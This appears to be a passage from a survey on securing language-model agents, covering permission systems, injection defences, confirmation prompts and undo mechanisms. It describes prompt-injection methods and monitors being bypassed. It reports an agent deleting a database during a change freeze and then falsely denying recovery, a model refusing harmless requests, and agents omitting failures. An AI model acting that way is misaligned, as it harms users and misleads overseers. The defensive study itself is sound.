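All these guarantees depend on someone having written the right policy. For Soteria, a language model drafted rules from each company's written policies and the researchers corrected them. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 rules. An airline can do that work, but a personal assistant might use any of the hundreds of thousands of tools available through MCP, few of which are likely to have contracts, and its user has no written policy from which a model could draft rules.

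Letting a model translate ordinary language into a formal planning language is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of such translations had the right meaning. If a user means "never pay more than $200 without asking" as a limit on total spending, but the model turns it into a rule about single payments, a verifier will correctly prove that a plan with ten payments of $190 obeys the model's rule.

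Trust then moves from the model that acts to the model that writes the rules. This is arguably better, because the model writes the rules from a trusted document before any attacker's text arrives, and a person can check them once and reuse them many times. This argument fails if a model writes new rules for each request and nobody checks them. *CapLite* (2026) addresses this problem with a defence for small models that does not depend on security rules or labels written by a model.

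Enforcing good rules can also leave an agent unable to finish its work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which software blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's results suggest that a plan can help by offering a safe alternative. The evidence on both sides is limited, and Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

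### The case for training the model instead

If a model reliably ignored planted instructions, it could read whatever it liked and change its plan whenever that was useful. Nobody would have to write policies or describe the output of every tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues' own tests contain some of the best evidence for this view. They ran 949 attacks on teams of agents without CaMeL:

| Model, without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
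|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

CaMeL could not have improved GPT-5.5's score and would have made it complete fewer tasks. But the low rates do not all mean the same thing. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed most ordinary tasks, so it may have failed the attacker's tasks for the same reason. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless requests, perhaps because it recognised AgentDojo as a test of injections.

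Training can also teach a model when to stop and ask. *Learning to Inject* notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which conflicted with a benchmark that expected immediate action, and suggests that training models to confirm sensitive operations may be an effective defence. Elkoussy and Perez used their rules as a training reward for a small model. On kinds of task it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance with the rules by 17.5. This shows that a model can learn to follow procedures in general, but the experiment did not include attempts to deceive it.

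The main reason for doubt is that a benchmark's attacks stay the same while real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity, since a large test with adaptive attackers found successful attacks against every leading model. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time, and 12 other defences almost as easily. The best current models are newer than those defences and have much lower attack success rates, as the previous section reported, but these measured rates don't guarantee protection.

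Monitoring by a second model has a mixed record too. NeMo Guardrails asks a language model to judge each call before it runs. When He and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, there were 11 violations both with and without it. On the long computer tasks, it reduced violations from 34 to 23, but success also fell.

An agent that only drafts text for its user has little to gain from CaMeL if its model already resists nearly every known attack. An agent that can pay people has more to gain, because one successful attack may do more harm than many unfinished tasks. Developers can also combine a fixed plan with a model trained to resist injection. The plan can't stop a quarantined model from returning a false list of restaurants, but the training should make this happen less often.

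## Can narrow permissions be restored for language-model agents?

The agent needs to send only one email for the dinner request, but its access to the user's account often lets it email anyone. Granting permissions separately for each task would limit the damage from a prompt injection. For this request, the agent could be allowed to send one email to Dana's address in the user's contacts, and that permission would end once the email was sent. CALO's users could set limits almost this narrow, but they had to think of them in advance. Some systems that researchers built in 2026 derive the limits from the request.

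### Compiling permissions from the request

ToolFence first uses a language model to read each tool's description and schema and record what kind of effect the tool has (such as reading, communicating, paying or deleting) and which of its inputs are sensitive. An email's recipient, for example, is sensitive because it determines who gets the information.

A language model then compiles the permissions for the task. It receives the user's request, the classifications and the schemas, but no web pages, emails or tool results, so text planted in those sources cannot influence it. It is instructed to choose the smallest set of permissions that will complete the task. Mentioning a hotel, for example, does not authorise a reservation. For every action with side effects, the model must cite the words in the request that justify it, and ordinary software checks that the request contains them.

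For the dinner request, the permissions for actions with side effects might look like this:

| Action | Uses | Where the sensitive inputs must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Book a table | 1 | Party size and day from the request; restaurant from the search results |
| Send an email | 1 | Address from the contact lookup |

The agent then works in its usual loop, choosing each call after reading the last result. Before a call runs, ordinary software checks that a permission covers the tool, that each sensitive input has the right value or source, and that the permission has uses left. If text on a restaurant's page causes the model to try to email a stranger, the software blocks the call because the address did not come from the contact lookup. CaMeL's policies can enforce the same rule, but its planning model has to write its program without seeing any results.

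The limit on uses also helps prevent double bookings. If the first restaurant is full, the agent gets its one permitted booking back and can try the second. If the reservation service doesn't respond, ToolFence treats the booking as possibly made and holds the permission until someone confirms whether it was, so the agent cannot book another table before then.

Sometimes the compiled permissions leave out a step that the task needs. The software then blocks the call and passes the missing permission to another language model, which can grant or refuse it. In a test with Llama 3.3, the agent completed 44.3 percent of tasks under attack with these later grants and 35.8 percent without them, compared with 40.1 percent for an unprotected agent.

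The developers of ToolFence tested it on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. Their version of Agent Security Bench adds instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory, MCPTox puts them in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over several emails, files or calendar entries. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, unprotected | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
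|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

CaMeL also stopped every AgentDojo attack in this test, but it completed only 43.1 percent of the ordinary tasks. It took 81.7 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 for an unprotected agent.

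Checking the inputs provided nearly half of the protection in a test with Llama 3.3 on Agent Security Bench. Attacks succeeded 45.4 percent of the time against an unprotected agent, 24.0 percent against ToolFence without the input checks and 5.1 percent against the full system. So an agent that can email only the right person is much safer than one that can email anyone. In a separate test on banking tasks, permissions that named only a tool let through 89 percent of unauthorised calls. Adding limits on the source of each input, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 6 percent without blocking any legitimate calls. The limits on source accounted for only about 5 points of that drop, partly because the developers had added many calls that broke the other two limits.

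The remaining errors on the banking tasks came from a single case in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A permission compiled from the user's request cannot guard against false information in that request.

The AgentLAB results are more worrying for a personal assistant, which reads many emails and calendar entries. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission. The attacks were also written in advance against a different model, so an attacker who adapted them to ToolFence might do better.

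Language models therefore still make several important decisions. The tests used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to compile permissions and review missing ones. If the classifying model failed to mark an email's recipient as sensitive, the software would allow any address. A person could correct that mistake once for all later tasks. A malicious tool description could also influence the classifier, so the agent's operator has to review the descriptions it works from. Few of the tools available through MCP are likely to get such a review.

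### Authority passed between agents

An agent may give part of a task to another agent, which then needs some authority of its own. Muruaga proposes that this authority should only ever shrink. A *scope* has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When an agent with one scope delegates to an agent whose role has another, the new scope is:

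(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each step keeps only the permissions that both scopes contain (∩) and every prohibition that either contains (∪), so permissions can disappear while prohibitions accumulate.

Suppose the main agent may search the web, read the calendar, book a table and send email, and it asks a research agent to find restaurants. The research agent's role allows it to search the web and save files. It gets permission only to search the web, because that is the only action allowed by both its role and the main agent's permissions. If a malicious page takes control of the research agent, the agent cannot send email, and it cannot gain permission to do so by delegating to a third agent.

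Each agent also has six limits, including ones on the number of irreversible actions, the computing cost and how far down the chain authority may pass. Whatever earlier agents have used counts toward these limits. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the set of resources an agent could damage never grows as authority passes down the chain, though it may stay the same if nobody gives later agents narrower roles.

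A gateway, which is ordinary software between the agents and their tools, enforces the rules. It holds a signed record of the current scope and checks every call against it, so an agent cannot gain authority by writing that it has permission. It also keeps a history of the session, so it can block a call because of an earlier one. For example, it can stop an agent that has read a confidential file from sending anything outside the company.

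The gateway made the expected decision in all 99 scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps and tested whether the software follows its own rules. In a test with real agents, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, the gateway reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75 and 100 percent, depending on the kind of account, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for attacks that destroyed data and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks that altered it.

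The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every call that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those calls.

The gateway is much less effective against a single harmful action of a permitted type. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4 percent of 510 attacks that did direct harm. It also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When one pair was removed from the list, 39.9 percent of the data thefts succeeded.

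The dinner request would need an exception because the agent has to read a private calendar and then email someone. Muruaga allows the person who starts a task to declare such exceptions in advance. But with the exception in place, the rule no longer distinguishes an email to Dana from one to a stranger. The design doesn't cover checks on individual inputs, so it would also need something like ToolFence's.

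Two other gaps matter for personal assistants. The gateway's history covers only one session, so an agent could read a file on Monday and send it on Tuesday. A research agent with very little authority also still returns text to a main agent with more. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, the planted instruction reached an agent that could send email in this way.

### A return to shared concepts

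Viv's planner could combine services because the services' developers had described them with the same concepts. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar shared description by using an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The software translates each tool call into a general type of action, so one rule about sending a message covers every email tool.

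An action can require a fact about the world, make it true, make it false or reveal whether it is true. The first three relations correspond to the preconditions and effects that Weld and Etzioni's planners needed, and the fourth covers actions such as looking up a contact.

Before each call, the software classifies the action as *ready*, *waiting* or *forbidden*. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An attacker has planted an email containing their own address and a statement that somebody has already verified it. Sending the file requires a verified recipient, and the email's statement does not count as verification, so the action is *waiting*. The software suggests looking Dora up in the contacts. The lookup returns a different address, so sending the file to the attacker's address becomes *forbidden*.

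The waiting category improves on a plain refusal because it gives the agent a safe way to continue. If Dora's address had been correct, the agent could have sent the file after the same lookup.

Ontologies were expensive partly because people wrote them by hand. Here GPT-4o proposed many of the rules after the researchers ran agents on AgentDojo tasks set aside for training. A logic program rejected proposals that contradicted existing rules, and the researchers checked the rest against further tasks. They added 24 rules this way, then froze the ontology before testing it.

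No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench or AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and changing tasks. The last two played no part in developing the rules, so these results are good evidence that the rules apply to new tools. But the rules also left many more tasks unfinished. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 67.4 to 58.8 percent on AgentDojo and from 46.7 to 20.0 percent on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, it fell from 73.3 to 26.7 percent.

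It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the ontology. The software removes suspicious text from tool results before the agent reads them, and it did so in 421 of 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs, and the ontology and related checks stopped or delayed such an action in 13. The agent carried out at least one of these actions in 26 runs, but none of them completed the attack.

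Xiong and colleagues tested versions without some of the other components. When they removed the reasoning about facts, 0.21 percent of attacks succeeded. When they removed the rule that every change must serve the user's goal, 1.7 percent succeeded. They did not report a version without the text editing, which may have stopped most of the attacks.

### Labels for side effects

Bixby's developers labelled which actions had side effects, and MCP now has a similar system. A developer can attach four hints to a tool, each of them true or false. The Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) explains what they mean and what a program should assume if a hint is missing:

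| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | It may change something |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | They may |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | It is not |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | It does |

These defaults are the reverse of Bixby's, which treated an unlabelled action as a harmless search. If a florist's developer forgot the hints on an ordering tool, a program that followed MCP's defaults would treat the order as potentially destructive, which is the better choice. But many developers leave the hints out, so a program that asked the user about every unlabelled tool would ask constantly. The programs that connect models to tools vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

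The distinction between destructive and additive operations also suits a personal assistant poorly. Sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox, and making a booking adds an entry to a restaurant's list. A careful developer could mark both as non-destructive, as the Model Context Protocol's blog advises for operations that only add. A program that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would then send the email to Dana, or to a stranger, without asking.

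A dishonest developer can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol's specification therefore requires programs to treat such hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that programs ask before sensitive operations, so a program can follow the specification without ever asking the user.

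Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, goes further and says that programs should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. This seems too sweeping, because asking the user for confirmation does little harm when an unknown server labels its tool destructive. The danger arises when a program relies on a hint to skip asking the user.

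Even accurate hints describe one tool at a time, so they do not reveal dangerous combinations of tools. Developers have proposed new labels for tools that handle private data or return untrusted content, which would help a program notice such combinations. These labels could supply some of the information that Muruaga's gateway needs, but the gateway would still have to do the enforcing.

### Does Apple enforce confirmation?

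Apple's App Intents is the closest current equivalent to Bixby's typed actions. App developers describe their content as "entities" and their operations as "intents". They can then match these to Apple's App Schemas, shared definitions that Siri uses to identify the category of each entity or intent.

Confirmation is partly the developer's job. In its documentation, Apple tells developers to call *requestConfirmation()*, which prompts the user to approve or cancel, before doing anything destructive or unsafe. If a developer forgets to call it, the user never sees that prompt.

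Siri can also ask for confirmation on its own. In the Apple developer forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer writes that Siri "may" ask the user to confirm intents with side effects, such as deletions, if the developer has adopted an App Schema. Another thread, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, explains that the system decides when to ask by assessing the risk at the time. Developers can require the user to unlock the device before an intent runs.

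Apple therefore offers more protection than Bixby did when developers forget to request confirmation, but it does not guarantee that Siri will ask the user before every side effect. The engineer said only that Siri "may" ask, and nobody in the threads explains how the system evaluates risk. A florist's developer who wants to be certain that users confirm each order still has to request confirmation. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists changes from June 2026 that add a way to ask before destructive or sensitive actions on shared or public content, but this too applies only if the developer adopts it.

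### Do users read what they approve?

A confirmation protects a user only if she reads it. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask programmers to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. This doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

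Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester did programming work in a test environment, the text of one routine request changed to show a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

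The automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews each call, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Shell commands are harder to read than a florist's order, so people might do better when asked about a $60 payment. But the decline over a session is probably not limited to programmers, and an assistant that asked about every search and calendar lookup would produce the same habit.

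Users also respond to frequent questions by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were extremely broad, such as one that allows any Python program to run. CALO's standing advice about autonomy instead added questions about particular kinds of action.

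The classifier reduces the number of questions, but it does not give the agent narrow permissions. It adds another automated judgement about each call, and Rehberger's attack got past it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Given the experiment, that advice will work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention.

Software could ask for permission less often by asking about a whole plan at once. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted a different approach rather than because they saw a danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. For the dinner request, a user could approve the restaurant, the time and the email to Dana together. The software would then have to limit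 the agent to what she had approved, for example with permissions like ToolFence's.

Muruaga would ask only about actions above a certain level of risk. The gateway scores each action as a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is. If the score passes a threshold, the action needs an approval that expires and works only once, for exactly those inputs, so an agent could not get approval for a $20 payment and then use it for a $200 one. This is close to Bixby's confirmation of a single order, except that the operator sets the threshold, with no say for the service's developer.

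The question should also give the user enough detail to judge the action. Instead of only asking "Allow `book_table`?", it should give the restaurant, the party size, the time and any cancellation fee. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before a call, partly so that they can notice data going to the wrong place. Ordinary software should build the question from the actual call, because a model that has followed an injected instruction might describe an email to a stranger as an email to Dana.

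Some effects do not appear in a command's inputs. A command that discards unsaved programming work looks the same whether it will destroy nothing or a week's work, and one that publishes code looks the same whether the destination is private or public. Anthropic now looks up both facts and gives them to its classifier before such a command runs. A person deciding whether to approve the command would need them too.

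## Can a language-model agent's mistakes be made recoverable?

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces.

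This was false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the database and blamed the agent's statement on hallucination. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

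The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, since the same model was wrong about the rollback. Replit's repairs did not depend on this explanation. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Vanlightly describes a second accident, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

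### Dry runs, snapshots and safe repeats

A *dry run* shows what a command would do without carrying it out. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repair faults in cloud services and are told to dry-run commands wherever possible. This catches some errors early, but only if the service supports dry runs. The result can also go out of date. For example, a restaurant's website might show a free table that someone else books a minute later.

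A *snapshot* is a saved copy of data to which software can return. The main danger of restoring one is that it erases later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file and then made a legitimate change to another paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased that change in all four versions of the test. A program that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file could remove only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undoing an agent's work in a database also erased later work, because deleting a table that the agent had created deleted a row that someone had since added to it.

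Setting a calendar entry to half past seven is *idempotent*, or safe to repeat, but booking a table usually isn't. A reservation service can make bookings safe to repeat by accepting an identifier with each request and recording which requests it has completed. If the connection drops, the agent can resend the request with the same identifier, and the service returns the first booking instead of making a second.

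The agent's own log is no substitute for the service's record. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that saving a request locally cannot supply a record that the service lacks, and that an error message alone doesn't prove that an action had no effect. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several systems for reliable execution and similarly concludes that their guarantees about outside effects either depend on explicit arrangements of this kind or exclude outside calls altogether.

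### The dinner request as a saga

In a *saga*, each step has its own compensating action. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the idea in 1987 for transactions that take a long time. If T is a step, C is its compensating action and step j fails, the software runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

When a step fails, a saga undoes the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this method to groups of language-model agents. The system records which steps depend on which, so if a flight reservation fails, it cancels the related hotel and train bookings.

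Suppose the agent handling the dinner request also puts the dinner in the user's calendar:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a table for four | Cancel the booking |
| 2 | Add the dinner to the calendar | Delete the entry |
| 3 | Email Dana the details | None |

The software books the restaurant and adds the calendar entry, but the mail server rejects the email. The software then deletes the calendar entry and cancels the booking, in that order. Unless the restaurant charges a fee, the user is back where she started.

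She might rather have kept the table and telephoned Dana when the email failed. A saga undoes all its completed steps if one fails, so someone has to decide which steps to group in it. A hotel booking could be grouped with the flight because the room is little use without it, but a dinner can usually go ahead even if one email fails.

A timeout is more dangerous than a rejection, because the server may have sent the email before the connection dropped. The software should check the sent-mail folder before it cancels the booking, or Dana could be left with directions to a cancelled dinner. Compensation can also fail, since it is a separate action with its own permissions, and the restaurant might accept cancellations only by telephone.

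### Why a sent email has no inverse

*POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it. Cancelling a booking can do this. But the email can't be reversed, because it told Dana where the user would be on Thursday and no tool can make her forget that.

Disclosing a secret can't be fully undone either. If an agent leaks a password, the user can change it so that the old one stops working, but this doesn't undo what a stranger has already read with it. A leaked medical record lacks even this partial remedy, because the user can't replace it with a new one.

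Waghmare and Sufi require three things before they call an action exactly restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user or agent must already have the authority to put it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They used these conditions in a five-level scale and applied it to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Example | Tools |
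|---|---|---|
| No effect | Searching for restaurants | 333 |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 31 |
| Compensable at a known cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can access an account | 39 |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | 115 |

So 115 of the 203 tools with side effects, or 57 percent, have no reliable undo. The count uses draft labels, which Waghmare and Sufi produced with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder. The draft may therefore be too optimistic.

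A single label can also be wrong for some uses of a tool. In another of their experiments, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor disappeared in all three. Whether an agent destroys the user's half-written email by closing a tab therefore depends on the browser and the website.

### Undoing a failed attempt

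Few systems for language-model agents include any form of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

STRATUS is one of the more thorough attempts. Before trying a repair, its agents record the state of the cloud service. They may then run up to 20 commands, each of which must have an undo. The software refuses destructive commands or converts them into recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. After the attempt, it calculates how bad the situation is:

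severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. STRATUS keeps the changes if severity is no higher after the attempt than before it. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses the listed commands, starting with the last. In one example, a repair raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the state with severity 15.

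Chen and colleagues prove that no completed attempt by STRATUS leaves severity above its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent makes changes at the same time. It doesn't cover what happens during an attempt, so customers could still notice a faulty update before STRATUS reversed it.

The ability to undo also made the agents much better at their job. These are the results on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o:

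| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Without undo, each new attempt started from whatever faulty state the last one had left. The test covered only thirteen problems and used GPT-4o, an old model, but the difference is large. The method would be harder to apply to a personal assistant, because cloud platforms keep descriptions of their intended state and can return to it, while a restaurant offers its customers no such mechanism.

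### Holding back what cannot be undone

If an email can't be unsent, software can at least delay sending it until every other step has succeeded, which is called a *delayed commit*. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delayed commits with compensating actions. For the dinner request, Atomix would book the table immediately, because it can cancel a booking. It would hold the email and tell the agent only that it was queued. If the remaining steps succeeded, Atomix would send the email; otherwise it would discard the email and cancel the booking.

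Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should never have gone out, because the task failed, timed out or became invalid in some other way. Each method faced 500 such cases:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Returning to a saved state and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

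Every method also sent all 500 emails that it should have sent, so Atomix did not avoid wrong emails by blocking everything. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails once programmers had written special code for the email tool. The last row shows that Atomix's result depends on how the tool is labelled. If a developer marks it as reversible, Atomix sends the email at once.

Delaying an email works only if the agent doesn't need the reply. If it has to ask Dana whether she is free, it must send the email before booking. In a task with two irreversible steps, the second may fail after the first has succeeded. Atomix then records which steps took effect and reports them to the operator.

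*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays more. It makes the agent's file changes in a private copy and holds every outgoing action in an "outbox". When the agent has finished, ordinary software examines all of the changes and outgoing actions together, then approves or discards them. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to use. Each deletion was permitted individually, but together they exceeded the number Cordon's policy allowed, so Cordon discarded them before any real file was deleted. A check like this might have saved Lemkin's database if the agent could have reached it only through Cordon.

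Cordon stopped the harmful step in all 45 risky workflows in the test, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Its developers built the workflows, so the perfect score is mainly evidence that the system works as designed. The agent also completed about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it, which is more reassuring. In a separate test of rollback, the agent could continue its work after all 15 of Cordon's rollbacks. It could not continue in any of the 15 trials that used the reset command of Git, a common tool for tracking versions of files, because the command left behind files that Git was not tracking.

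For the dinner request, Cordon would presumably put the booking in the outbox along with the email, so the agent would find out only at the end if the restaurant was full. Atomix's approach of booking first and cancelling if necessary suits this task better, as long as cancelling is cheap.

### How well do agents recover by themselves?

Language models can improvise responses to errors that nobody planned for. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with failures that the agent's instructions did not mention. In two scheduling problems, machines broke down temporarily or permanently. In a third problem, the agent had to book flights for three people one at a time, and the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the first two bookings.

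They compared an ordinary agent, an agent with added instructions and examples on recovery, SagaLLM, which plans in advance, and their own system. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it runs compensating actions in reverse order and adds a summary to the model's context. Each cell gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4:

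| Failure | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third flight booking fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

With GPT-5.4 and recovery instructions, the improvising agent handled both kinds of breakdown every time, while SagaLLM, which plans in advance, succeeded in one run out of six. In an extra test without limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. But the improvising agents never cleaned up properly after the failed flight booking. GPT-5.4 failed to do so even with RAC, perhaps because the model still had to work out which tool would cancel which booking.

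Three runs per cell can only suggest a pattern. SagaLLM may also have done worse than it should have, because Perera and colleagues could not get the original code to work and had to rebuild parts of it.

On existing customer-service tasks, whose instructions did describe the possible failures, the ordinary agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 82 percent of the time for an airline, 90 percent for a shop and 45 percent for a telephone company. RAC succeeded 97, 100 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. Handing the problem to a person without leaving side effects counted as success.

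Agents do much worse when errors are frequent and the test counts leftover side effects as failures. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30 percent chance of a fault, far more than a real service should have, and required the agent to finish without duplicates or unwanted changes. Using GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded in 17 of 30 shop tasks with Atomix and in 16 by returning to a saved state. With each of the other six methods, including running without transactions, it succeeded in at most 7 percent. The most difficult faults occurred when the tool had acted but its reply never arrived.

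There don't seem to be comparable figures for the newest models, which may well recover more often. The tests so far suggest that models are fairly good at finding another way forward but much less reliable at undoing what they have already done. Software can undo actions if it knows which action cancels which. RAC lets a developer declare this in MCP, for instance by naming `cancel_flight` as the compensating action for `book_flight`. If RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Bixby has the same default, which is unsafe because a sent email would be handled as if nothing had happened. It would be safer to tell the user that the step cannot be undone.

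### Failures that the agent does not mention

A user can't repair a failure she doesn't know about. For the dinner request, an agent whose email to Dana had failed might finish with "Your table is booked for half past seven." This is true, but the user will assume that Dana knows about the booking. When a Bixby service raised an error that its developer had declared, the platform had to run the response attached to that error. A language-model agent receives the error as text, and nothing in the basic design makes it tell the user. A developer can instruct the model to mention every failure, but the model still writes the report and can leave one out.

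Ordinary software could write part of it instead. Every call and reply already passes through that software, so it could list the booking as completed and the email as failed, and show this next to the model's answer. When no reply arrived, it should list the result as unknown, because the agent may send a second email if it wrongly treats the first as failed, or leave Dana uninformed if it wrongly treats it as sent. The user would still depend on the model to mention problems that produce no error, such as a restaurant page that loads normally but shows last year's opening hours.

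The list should also include the available ways to recover. Lemkin asked the model whether a rollback was possible and got a wrong answer. Replit's rollback system was the better source.
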